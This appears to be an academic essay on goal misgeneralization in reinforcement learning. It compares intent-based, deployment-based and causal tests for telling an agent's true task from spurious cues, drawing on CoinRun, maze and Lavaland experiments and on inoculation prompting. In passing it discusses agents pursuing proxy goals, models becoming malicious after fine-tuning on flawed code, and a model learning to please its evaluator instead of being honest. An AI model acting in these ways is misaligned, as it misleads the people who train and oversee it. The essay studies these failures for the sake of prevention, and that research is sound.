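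The premise that a task is whatever its designer wants done has a further problem. Langosco and colleagues set out to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, and one of them devised the CoinRun experiment for that purpose. Presumably they hoped that the agent would run past the coin, but that hope did not make running past the coin its task, just as an examiner who hopes that candidates fall for a trick question does not make the wrong answer right. It is more plausible that a task is what the designer assigns. But an assignment is a public act, and its content depends on what the designer wrote and how others would ordinarily understand it. For CoinRun, that means going back to the name, the description and the code.

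The evidence of the designers' intent is better for the maze game with the mouse and the cheese than for CoinRun, which has no earlier version where the coin's position varies. The original maze game placed the cheese at random, and Langosco and colleagues fixed it in the corner only for their experiment. The random placement shows that the game's designers cared about the cheese and not the corner.

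Designers can save others from having to infer their intent by writing down how they will judge success. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does this for a set of small test environments. Each has a reward function, which the agent is trained on, and a separate performance function, which measures the behaviour the designers intended. The performance function settles whose intent counts and what it was. But the agent never sees that function, so it can receive every available reward and still have no way of knowing how its designers will judge it.

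### Levels nobody had in mind

People form intentions about the situations they think of. When the coin moves, the reward function still has a clear value to go by, since the character either touches the coin or doesn't. Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the reward function has no clear value.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line was in a random place each time, so no location was a useful cue. They then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so that it had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems".

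Whether the agent chose correctly depends on what the designer wanted. A designer who wanted lines would say that it chose wrongly, and one who wanted yellow things would say that it chose well. For a designer who wanted only yellow lines, neither object is worth pursuing, so the test has no right answer. All three could have built the same training mazes with the same rewards. Perhaps the most realistic designer never considered the question. If asked afterwards, this designer might say "Lines, I suppose," but would be deciding on the spot, not reporting an earlier wish. It would be strange if that decision could make the agent's earlier choice a mistake.

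One possible reply is that designers know more about what they want than they have put into words. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), for example, assumes that the designer knows the true reward function "implicitly". This assumption is reasonable in many cases. Someone who builds a delivery robot without thinking about lava still doesn't want it to drive into lava, because that would conflict with other wishes, such as getting the robot back. It is hard to see which other wishes would decide between a red line and a yellow gem. The moved coin is an intermediate case. Most people would say "the coin" without much hesitation, but a designer who wanted agents that can complete levels might not.

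An agent's choice doesn't show what its designer meant it to do. In the mazes that Brown and Young used, shape tended to matter more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the line and the gem. They gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training rewarded consistency. Reversing the order of two training stages whose goals shared a feature could change the final preferences significantly. These preferences come from the network and its training history, and Brown and Young can try to predict them without deciding which object an agent should have preferred.

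### Treating the written reward as evidence

According to the intent test, getting the coin is the CoinRun agent's task because the designer intended it to be, but the agent has no access to that intent. A defender of the test can accept this, because people can have orders they haven't yet opened. The test would then define the task but have no bearing on what the agent could have learned. Most researchers have preferred to look for ways to convey the intent to the agent.

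The papers agree that a learner needs some source of information about the designer's intent. *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, on classifiers that mistake, for example, the background of a photograph for the bird, states that preventing such errors "necessarily requires additional information beyond labeled data". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explicitly assumes that machines can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and adds that some intentions may have no simple formal statement.

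The reward function is an obvious source of information about the designer's intent, but an ordinary agent receives only the numbers it produces. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that has the written reward function and asks what the robot should infer from it. The paper proposes treating the function as evidence of what the designer wants, but only in the environments the designer had in mind. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so the value her reward function gives to lava is not evidence of whether she wants the robot to cross it.

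The inference starts from a model of Alice. A path $\xi$ through an environment has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the time spent on grass, and a reward function is a list of weights $w$, so that the path earns $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice has true weights $w^*$ that she can't state perfectly. She writes weights $\tilde w$ for the training environment $\tilde M$, and the robot assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there by her true standards:

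$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big|\,\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\pi$ is Alice's model of how the robot will behave in training if it follows the weights she writes, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing them. A large $\beta$ means that she rarely writes weights that lead to poor results.

Next, the robot turns this around with Bayes' rule. It works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written weights and calls the average features of that behaviour $\tilde\phi$. For every candidate $w$ for the true weights, it then calculates

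$$P(w=w^*\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

The numerator is large if the behaviour scores highly under the weights $w$. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same quantity over all the reward functions that Alice might have written, so a candidate that scores every behaviour highly gains no advantage. $P(w)$ is the candidate's prior probability. The sum is usually too large to compute, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one of their approximations, the robot treats the behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times and applies inverse reinforcement learning to these imaginary demonstrations.

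In the corridor with five cells, let the two features be whether the agent touches the coin and whether it reaches cell 4, and suppose the designer has written the coin goal, with weights $(1,0)$. In the training level the coin lies on cell 4, so every path has either both features or neither. The coin goal $(1,0)$ and the end goal $(0,1)$ therefore give the same score to every possible behaviour, so their numerators are equal, and so are their values of $\tilde Z$. Although the designer's reward function refers only to the coin, the robot learns nothing from it about whether the designer wanted the coin or the end, and if the two goals were equally plausible beforehand, they still are.

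What the robot does with this uncertainty is a separate decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it cautious. It draws a sample of candidate reward functions from its beliefs and chooses the path with the best result under the least favourable candidate:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\min_{w\in\{w_i\}}w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

In the changed corridor, where the coin is on the ledge, going straight for the coin earns 0 under the end goal, and running to cell 4 and staying there earns 0 under the coin goal. But the agent has ten steps, so it can reach cell 4 on its fourth step, turn round and jump to the coin on its seventh. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, this path earns 0.729 under the end goal and $0.9^6\approx0.531$ under the coin goal. Its worst case is 0.531, and no other path has a better worst case. A cautious agent would therefore take this path, which gets the coin a little late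 if the designer wanted the coin and loses nothing if the designer wanted the agent to reach the end.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a similar situation in a grid world called Lavaland. In one version, the robot has two sensors that both identify grass, dirt and targets correctly during training. The test maps also contain lava, which one sensor reads as a target and the other as grass. A robot that takes the written reward function literally can end up in the lava if the function relies on the wrong sensor. The cautious robot treats a reward function that relies on the other sensor as just as likely, so it heads for a target that both sensors recognize. It entered lava less often than the literal robot, both in this version and in a harder one with no lava detector, where it had to work from 50 raw measurements of each piece of ground. All methods did considerably worse when a classifier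 first sorted the ground into grass, dirt and target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones, and would leave a giant pot of gold alone. If episodes in the changed corridor lasted only six steps, the agent couldn't reach both places, so every path would have a worst case of 0 and the rule couldn't rank them. The list of candidates also has to include the right ones. A robot whose features include coins but not positions can't consider the possibility that its designer cared about the end.

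The tie between the two goals also depends on assuming that the designer judges reward functions only by the behaviour they produce in training. Real designers have other reasons for choosing a reward. Somebody who cared about the end of the level could have rewarded the character's position, so the choice of a coin is at least a hint that the coin mattered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way listeners interpret a remark by considering what else the speaker could have said. A human listener would probably learn something from the word "coin", even if the alternatives would have led to the same behaviour. The researchers call their own model of the designer's errors relatively simple and suggest richer ones. The reward code is therefore some evidence that the OpenAI group wanted the coin, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choice made no difference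 in the training levels.

More observations can break the tie. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the method treats them all as observations of the same intent. If the designer of the corridor also had to write a reward function for the changed level, a mistake about the coin would affect the agent's behavior there, so what she wrote would be evidence of what she intended. The agent can also ask for help when it is uncertain. CHAI's *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports that this mostly works, with "substantial weaknesses". Asking only helps if the agent notices that there is something to ask about, and an agent that has successfully run to the end of 100,000 levels may see no reason to ask about a coin halfway along.

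### Stating the goal in words

A designer could instead tell the agent in words what to do, as Starace argued in a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*. A reward is a single number, so different tasks can easily share the same rewards, but a designer can state in a sentence which task they mean. In this approach, the policy takes an encoding of the instruction as input along with the observation. Language should usually lose less of the designer's meaning than rewards do, but a careless sentence can be as ambiguous as a reward. The original description of CoinRun's goal is an example.

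Adding the words "get the coin" to every CoinRun training level would achieve nothing by itself. A policy that ignored the words would earn as much reward as one that obeyed them, and a network with no prior knowledge of English would have no reason to connect "coin" with the round yellow object. The network would have to learn what the words mean from other tasks with other instructions or from earlier training on text.

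Even when an agent responds to instructions, their scope can be ambiguous. Dorn et al. (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where the researchers could specify some goals explicitly and not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice was "often inexplicable". *STEVE-1* (2023) describes an agent that follows text or video instructions in the video game Minecraft. When shown a video of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch it. This resembles the choice between the line and the gem, since a video of a cow is also a video of an animal. If there is no cow nearby, punching a different animal could be a sensible approximation. The researchers noticed fewer such errors in models trained on more data.

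Language models offer a better test of whether words can break a tie, because they have already learned what the words mean. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short mathematics problems so that every answer was correct, in Spanish and in capital letters. Spanish and capitals therefore always appeared together in training, as the coin and the end of the level did. The researchers then continued training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these examples (fine-tuning). Afterwards, the model used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated requests.

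Tan and colleagues trained a second model on the same problems and answers but put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When they tested the model without that sentence, it answered in English and still often used capitals. A third model, trained with a sentence about always capitalizing its responses, answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The added sentence determined which of two traits that always appeared together in training the model carried over to new requests. The sentence about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, but this didn't happen when they repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

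Another training mixture had half of its answers in Spanish and half in French. Without any added sentence, the model later answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. When the Spanish half included the sentence about speaking Spanish, the model reliably answered in French. Adding the corresponding sentence to the French half had the opposite effect.

With these sentences, the designer asks for the trait that the model should *not* keep, without ever stating the trait that is wanted. The model then keeps less of the unwanted trait once the request is removed. Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. A CoinRun designer using this method would tell the agent during training to run to the end of the level, then later remove the instruction, hoping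 that the agent would still pursue the coin.

The effect depends on what the sentence means. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws, which tends to make them malicious in unrelated conversations too. A sentence telling the model that it was malicious reduced this spillover, and so did one saying that its code often contained subtle errors. A similarly worded sentence that didn't mention the errors didn't help, and neither did a meaningless string. The researchers also taught a model to associate the name Alice with capitals and the name Bob with Spanish. Sentences that relied on such an association worked only after the model had learned it.

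Tan and colleagues trained on written answers and used no rewards, so the parallel with CoinRun is incomplete. Still, their results show that a learner with enough background knowledge can treat two perfectly correlated features differently because of an instruction. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, the instruction becomes part of the training record $D$, so the two goals no longer have to predict $D$ equally well. The CoinRun agent received no information about the designer's intent, but a learner of this kind can receive it.

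The designer still has to know what instruction to give. For CoinRun, a useful one would be "get the coin, wherever it is", or "get to the end, and don't worry about the coin". A designer who writes either one has already imagined a level where the coin isn't at the end, and could just as well have added a few such levels to the training set.

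## The deployment distribution as the test

Designers usually know something about where people will use an agent, even if they have no settled wishes about levels that nobody imagined. The deployment test relies on that knowledge. Under this test, a feature is a spurious cue if and only if it accompanies reward in training and stops predicting reward in the deployment distribution. In the levels where Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, touching it still earned a reward of 10 and reaching the end earned nothing, so the end of the level was the spurious cue.

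This test doesn't require reconstructing what a few people at OpenAI intended in 2018. It also fits how researchers work. As Bell and Wang observe, researchers typically investigate spuriousness only when a test set exposes a failure, so they rarely call a cue spurious if it causes no failures in testing.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known account of this kind. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. For example, a network that relies on the surrounding grass may seem to recognize cows well but miss a cow on a beach.

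Geirhos and colleagues' simplest illustration uses small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, a star is always in the top right or bottom left, and a moon is always in one of the other two corners. At least three rules separate the classes: go by the shape, go by the location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on new pictures from the same source, so an ordinary test can't show which one a network has learned. When they tested a simple three-layer network on pictures where the location no longer matched the class, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the location.

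Geirhos and colleagues call location a shortcut because it works on new pictures from the training source but fails on pictures where the shapes have moved. Shape works on both, and they call it the intended solution. In CoinRun, the OpenAI group's test levels correspond to the new pictures from the training source, and the levels with moved coins correspond to the pictures with moved shapes.

Geirhos and colleagues' test still depends on which solution is intended, so it isn't a pure deployment test. They concede that this choice is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations. They also require a good test on unfamiliar data to have a well-defined intended solution, which a test on white noise would lack. A pure deployment test would drop this requirement and use only what predicts reward in the new data.

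### A shift that separates two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formal version of the move from training to deployment, which they call a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*. It consists of a training distribution $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$, a deployment distribution $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ and three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $C$, with

$$0\le\alpha<\beta\le1,\qquad C\ge0.$$

A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, where $C$ is again the margin of lost return. The rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1, as in the CoinRun experiment.

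Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest average return over the training distribution, but in practice it only gets close. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model an imperfect training algorithm as one that may return any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Their Theorem 1 applies to goals whose returns lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, the algorithm may return a policy that, in deployment, is optimal for the rival goal but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return under the true goal.

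The corridor with five cells shows why. Suppose that 1 percent of the training levels have the coin on the ledge and that later rewards count in full. The end-runner earns a reward of 1 in 99 percent of levels and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.99, while the best possible average is 1. An algorithm that stops within 0.01 of the best average may return the end-runner, which earns 0 in deployment if every level there has the coin on the ledge. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, the end-runner loses even less in training, about 0.008 on average. In general, a policy that always pursues the rival goal loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

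Theorem 1 shows only that training could produce the end-runner. The coin-seeker is also within 0.01 of the best average, and the theorem doesn't predict which policy training will produce, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out the learner's biases. The theorem also applies with $\varepsilon=0$ when $\alpha=0$, meaning the coin never moves in training. In that case, even an algorithm that maximizes the average return exactly may produce the end-runner, so a better optimizer can help only if the coin is moved in some training levels.

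### Minimax expected regret

If exceptions are too rare to affect an average, one remedy is to stop averaging over a fixed mixture of levels. *Regret* is the best achievable return minus the return that the policy gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

The *minimax expected regret* objective is to find the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary, who knows the policy, chooses the distribution of levels to make its regret as large as possible:

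$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

In the corridor, with the discount factor of 0.9, the end-runner has a regret of 0 in the ordinary level and 0.81 in the changed level. An adversary would choose only changed levels, however rare they were in the original mixture, so the end-runner's worst-case regret is 0.81. The coin-seeker has a regret of 0 in both levels, so its worst-case regret is 0. An algorithm that gets within 0.01 of the smallest worst-case regret therefore can't return the end-runner.

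Theorem 2 generalizes this. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in any deployment distribution over the same set of levels. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret in deployment is no greater than its worst-case regret. The smallest possible worst-case regret is 0, because a policy that sees the whole level can play each one optimally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for every possible distribution must be one of these approximate minimax-regret policies.

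The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters. A corridor agent that can't see the coin could try the ledge first and then go on to cell 4, reaching it on its fifth step, but its regret would be about 0.07 in the ordinary level. If it tried cell 4 first, its regret would be about 0.28 in the changed level. No policy has a regret of 0 in both levels, and an agent trained against an adversary might keep visiting the ledge even if people only ever used the agent in ordinary levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to their bound for this unavoidable regret. This regret could matter in CoinRun, where the agent sees only an image centred on its character.

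The adversary should also maximize regret rather than simply minimize the agent's return. An adversary that minimized return could put the coin on a ledge too high to reach, so every policy would earn 0 and the agent would have nothing to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such adversaries in a maze with cheese. For most training mixtures, about 80 percent of the levels the adversary kept had the cheese walled off, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary levels their generator produced. The agents did badly everywhere, including in ordinary levels.

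The adversary needs access to distinguishing levels and a reliable reward in them. If it can choose only corridors with the coin on cell 4, the end-runner has a regret of 0 in every one and passes. Theorem 2 doesn't cover the changed level in that case, because the adversary can't choose it. If the reward code gives 1 for reaching cell 4 in the changed level, the end-runner has a regret of 0 there and the coin-seeker has a regret of 0.729, so the adversary pushes the agent to ignore the coin. The method amplifies whichever goal the reward function favours in levels where the two goals differ.

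### Mice, cheese and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three small maze games: the two cheese mazes, with the corner and the dish, and a version of the game with keys and chests. In the keys and chests game, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and most distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them. This classification of levels is only approximate, because a detour for several keys is sometimes worth making.

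They compared ordinary training with two methods that approximate the regret-maximizing adversary. Ordinary training, or *domain randomization*, draws levels from a fixed mixture. *Robust prioritized level replay* estimates the agent's regret on newly drawn levels, stores those with the highest regret and trains on them. *ACCEL* does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but couldn't separate the cheese from the corner or the dish, so they could produce more levels with the cheese elsewhere only by altering such levels that had already been found.

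To estimate regret, both methods need a value for the best possible return in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of getting it. One takes the highest return that any version of the agent has achieved in that level. The other computes the true maximum by searching the maze, which is possible in a small game but usually not elsewhere.

Ordinary training needed about 10 percent of levels to be distinguishing in both the key game and the corner maze. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced mice that went for the cheese at 1 percent, and some did so at smaller shares. ACCEL with the exact maximum worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The adversaries generally picked distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the underlying mixture, as expected from the argument for Theorem 2.

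At low enough shares, agents trained by every method except ACCEL with the exact maximum pursued the rival goal. In the key game, ACCEL with the estimated maximum did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely reach a high return by chance in a level with only three chests, so the estimated maximum for these levels was too low and their regret seemed small. The adversary therefore favoured other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the greatest possible regret, and in this game the shortfall was evidently large.

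They also checked that the low scores came from pursuing the wrong goal and not from poor navigation. The agents still did well in ordinary levels, and they scored highly on the rival goal in the levels where their true return was low. For the corner maze, the researchers tested one agent from each training setup with the cheese in each of 122 positions in the same maze. Some agents that did well overall still failed to get the cheese when it was in certain positions.

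Another variation tested how much the distinguishing levels have to differ from the others. When these levels kept the cheese within a square around the corner, ordinary training did badly in the full maze, whatever the size of the square. The regret-based methods picked out these levels too, and in some cases the mouse then went for cheese anywhere in the maze.

### The same agent in different deployments

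Suppose a company trains one CoinRun agent and sells two copies. One customer uses the original level generator, and the other moves the coins away from the end of the level. The copies have identical networks and training histories, but the end of the level is a spurious cue only for the second copy. If the first customer later moves the coins too, the cue becomes spurious for the first copy without any change to the agent.

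An agent can misgeneralize on one deployment distribution and not on another without contradiction. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines misgeneralization in these relative terms, so that an agent trained on certain distributions misgeneralizes on certain new ones. But the CoinRun result is supposed to show that something went wrong in training, and under the deployment test, whether it did can depend on where somebody decides to deploy the agent a year later.

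In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) describe a researcher who photographs animals in summer, some species in eastern Russia and others in the west. The landscape is an excellent guide to the species until winter, when each group migrates to the other's territory. For their own test, Lynch and colleagues generated pictures of four dog breeds on six kinds of background. In one of the training sets, 97 percent of the bulldogs had the same background, and none of the bulldogs in the corresponding test set had it. They note that relying on context isn't always harmful and that people do it too.

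If people only ever play the default levels, an agent that aims for the end of the level is harmless, because it gets every coin that a coin-seeking agent would get. The deployment test then classifies neither the coin nor the end as spurious, since both predict reward perfectly. Like training, the test doesn't show which of them is the task.

Some people will find the deployment test too lenient. Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish fine shades of colour in a maze but were actually smelling the paint. The ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Nobody planned to use the rats in other mazes, and smell was as reliable as colour in the original one, but the experimenters still considered it the wrong cue because they were studying vision. A defender of the test could say that the experiment with controlled smell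 was the deployment, but the experimenters chose it because they already regarded smell as the wrong cue.

The test also needs a threshold. If the coin is away from the end in 2 percent of deployment levels, reaching the end still predicts reward in the other 98 percent. Lynch and colleagues use a strict standard that requires the correlation to be positive in training and negative in the test, so a background uncorrelated with the breed in the test would not qualify. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues require a misgeneralizing agent to receive low reward but never formally define "low". With $\beta$ and $C$, one can state how often and how badly the end-runner fails, but someone still has to decide how much failure is acceptable.

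### Choosing the set of levels

A designer who doesn't know where people will use the agent can try to prepare it for many kinds of level. Methods for *unsupervised environment design*, such as prioritized level replay and ACCEL, do this by adapting the training levels to the agent as it learns. They usually start from a set $\Theta$ of everything that can vary, such as grid size and obstacle positions. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the standard guarantee for the regret game: if the rewards meet certain conditions and neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing its strategy alone, the agent can solve every solvable level in $\Theta$.

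The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of $\Theta$. An agent that runs to the end of each level and never dies solves every level from the original CoinRun generator. If $\Theta$ also includes the coin's position, the same agent fails in most levels. The guarantee gives no reason to prefer one set over the other.

Much recent work concerns which levels to pick from a given set. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) compares the levels that several methods select in a small grid game, and finds that domain randomization still supplies unsolvable and trivial levels at the end of training. *Learnability* is a popular alternative to regret, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose training levels. A level's learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds, so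 it is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

Choosing levels by learnability could be a poor way to expose an end-runner. Suppose that in the changed level it touches the coin on the ledge by accident in 5 percent of its attempts, and that in another level an obstacle kills it half the time. Without discounting, the changed level has a regret of 0.95 and the obstacle level 0.5, so a regret-based method would pick the changed level. The changed level's learnability is only 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for the obstacle level, so a learnability-based method would pick the obstacle level and the agent would practise jumping. If the end-runner never touched the coin, the changed level would have a learnability of 0, the same as a level it had mastered. These numbers are invented, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization.

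Other researchers are widening the set itself. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies, which compete in a zero-sum game. A language model asked to vary CoinRun might well move the coin, since its training data includes text about games with coins. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), a program chooses the task and the level together, instead of choosing levels for one fixed task. That would be a natural way to separate the coin goal from the end goal, but each task needs a definition that applies in every level it might be paired with.

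At the extreme, a designer could allow every conceivable level. Some would contain yellow discs that give no reward, and others blue square coins that give a reward of 10. There would be coins painted on the background, which the character can't touch, and invisible coins in mid-air. If the reward code checks for contact with an object of the type "coin", then colour, roundness, position and even looking like a coin would each fail to predict reward in some levels. Only contact with such an object would predict reward in all of them. Almost every visible feature would be spurious, and an agent that receives only images would have no other features to use.

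No sensible designer would demand this, and most would restrict the set to levels that might plausibly come up. They would include levels where the coin has been moved but not levels where it is invisible. But which levels are plausible depends on what the agent is for. The designer of obstacle courses, who used the coin only to mark the finish, might see no reason to include a level with the coin halfway along.

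### Rewards in the new levels

Testing whether a cue "stops predicting reward" in new levels requires knowing the rewards in those levels. During training, the reward signal supplies them, but in deployment there is often no reward signal because training is over. Someone therefore has to decide how the reward function extends to the new levels before applying the test, and the level distribution doesn't determine that choice.

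In the changed corridor, the end is the spurious cue if the goal is to reach the coin, and vice versa. The deployment levels, their frequencies and the agent are the same in both cases.

The stars and moons example has the same problem. A picture with a star in a moon's usual corner needs a label before anyone can mark the network's answer wrong. Geirhos and colleagues labelled it "star", as nearly everyone would. Someone sorting the pictures by corner would label it "moon", and shape would then be the shortcut. The training pictures fit both ways of labelling, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a network couldn't infer the difference from these pictures.

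This step is easy to overlook in games. Describing the experiment with the line and the gem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that the training object earned reward because of its shape, not its colour. Every object that earned reward in those mazes had both that shape and that colour, so the rewards can't have been for one and not the other. The statement makes sense as a decision about how to score the test mazes, and the deployment test has a clear result because that decision has already been made.

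The two obvious ways to extend the reward function are to run the training code in the new levels and see what it rewards, and to ask what the designer would have wanted there. The first makes the answer depend on what produces the reward, which is what the causal test examines, and the second is the intent test again. So in CoinRun the deployment test can't give an answer without relying on one of the other two tests.

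The objection has less force when the outcomes don't depend on what the designer intended. Patients at a new hospital either have pneumonia or don't, whatever the designer of an X-ray classifier had in mind, and a doctor can eventually find out. The position of the metal token no longer predicts the disease there. But people still chose the disease as the thing to predict, and the training labels might have fitted something else equally well, such as what a radiologist would write in a report. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a case of this kind. If an evaluator never makes a mistake in training, an agent may learn to predict the evaluator's judgement instead of being honest, and it will get the same rewards. The two behaviours differ only when the evaluator is wrong, and a designer who scored deployment by the evaluator's judgement would not detect the problem.

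Still, a defender of the deployment test can reasonably reply that deployment determines which disagreements matter, even if it may not settle who is right. Many goals fit the rewards from the training corridor, including "reach the last cell" and "touch the right-hand wall". If every corridor in deployment ends in a wall directly after the last cell, nobody needs to choose between those two. The same goes for round things and yellow things if all the coins are round and yellow and nothing else is either. A designer can group the goals that call for the same behaviour wherever people will use the agent, and ask only which group is right.

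The deployment distribution also determines how much return an agent can lose by pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the coin is away from the end in one deployment level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end, and plays the other levels perfectly, can lose at most 0.001 of average return, even if the true goal is to reach the coin. If the coin is away from the end in every level, the agent can lose the entire return. Establishing the right goal is therefore more worthwhile in the second case, whichever goal turns out to be right.

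The reply is convincing, but it changes the test's purpose to identifying the questions a designer has to answer, and the designer needs some other basis for the answers. This is still true with an adversary that maximizes regret, since it can only compare the agent's behaviour with rewards that somebody has already specified. In the corridor, the designer has to decide what a character standing on cell 4 should earn while the coin lies on the ledge, and can't work that out from how often the situation occurs.

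## The causal structure of the reward as the test

Under the causal test, a feature belongs to the task if changing it alone changes the reward. Such a change is called an *intervention*. Anyone with the CoinRun code can try one by building a level with the coin away from the end, walking the character to the end and reading off the reward. The reward moves when the coin moves and stays with the coin when only the end wall moves, so the coin is part of the task and the end of the level is a spurious cue.

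This test is attractive because it doesn't depend on what a few people wanted in 2018, and it gives the same answer for two copies of an agent that different customers use in different levels. It also distinguishes between the two goals, which fit the training record equally well, because the code that produced the rewards refers to only one of them. Langosco and colleagues seem to have something like this test in mind when they call the coin the "true source of reward".

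The test uses a definition of spurious correlation that Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, set out in *Spurious Correlation: A Causal Interpretation* (1954). In one of his examples, groups of people with more married members eat less candy. Older people are more often married and also eat less candy, and among people of the same age the correlation nearly disappears. Age causes both, so the correlation between marriage and candy is spurious.

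Judea Pearl's *Causality* (2000) gives the modern notation. $P(R\mid X=x)$ is the probability of an outcome $R$ among cases where $X$ happens to be $x$. $P(R\mid do(X=x))$ is the probability of $R$ when somebody sets $X$ to $x$, overriding whatever normally determines it. A correlation between $X$ and $R$ is spurious if $P(R\mid X=x)$ varies with $x$ but $P(R\mid do(X=x))$ doesn't. Bell and Wang cite Pearl for this sense of "spurious", and their example of tides and moonlight fits it.

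### From the seed to the reward

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Cobbe and colleagues describe CoinRun in enough detail to draw one. The seed determines the layout, meaning the platforms, the obstacles and the point where the level ends. The generator always puts the coin at that point, so the end of the level determines the coin's position. The layout and the agent's actions determine the character's path. The path and the coin's position determine whether the character touches the coin, which is the only direct cause of the reward.

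Let $W$ be the position of the end, $C$ the position of the coin, $T$ whether the character touches the coin and $E$ whether it reaches the end. Then

$$C=W,\qquad T=\mathbf{1}[\text{path meets }C],\qquad E=\mathbf{1}[\text{path reaches }W],\qquad R=10\,T.$$

The first equation, the generator's rule, makes $T$ and $E$ equal in every training level. *CoinRun* (2023), which reports an attempt to correct the agent's behaviour, writes out the two goals in much the same way.

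Moving the coin means replacing $C=W$ with something like "$C$ is halfway along" and leaving the other equations unchanged. A path to the end then has $E=1$ but $T=0$, so it gets no reward. Changing $E$ while holding $T$ fixed does not change the reward.

However, the result depends on where the intervention enters the graph. If someone lengthens the level before the generator places the coin, the coin and the reward move right along with the end of the level. The reward stays where it was only if the wall is moved after the coin is placed. A defender of the test can correctly reply that the first change doesn't hold everything else fixed, because it also moves the coin. But holding the coin fixed means suspending the generator's rule, which some people might not accept.

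### Running to the end as a means

The comparison with tides and moonlight is imperfect because raising the tide doesn't affect the light, while running to the end of a training level does produce reward. If the character stands still in one copy of a training level and runs to the end in another, the first copy yields 0 and the second yields 10. By Pearl's criterion, the correlation between running to the end and getting the reward is therefore not spurious.

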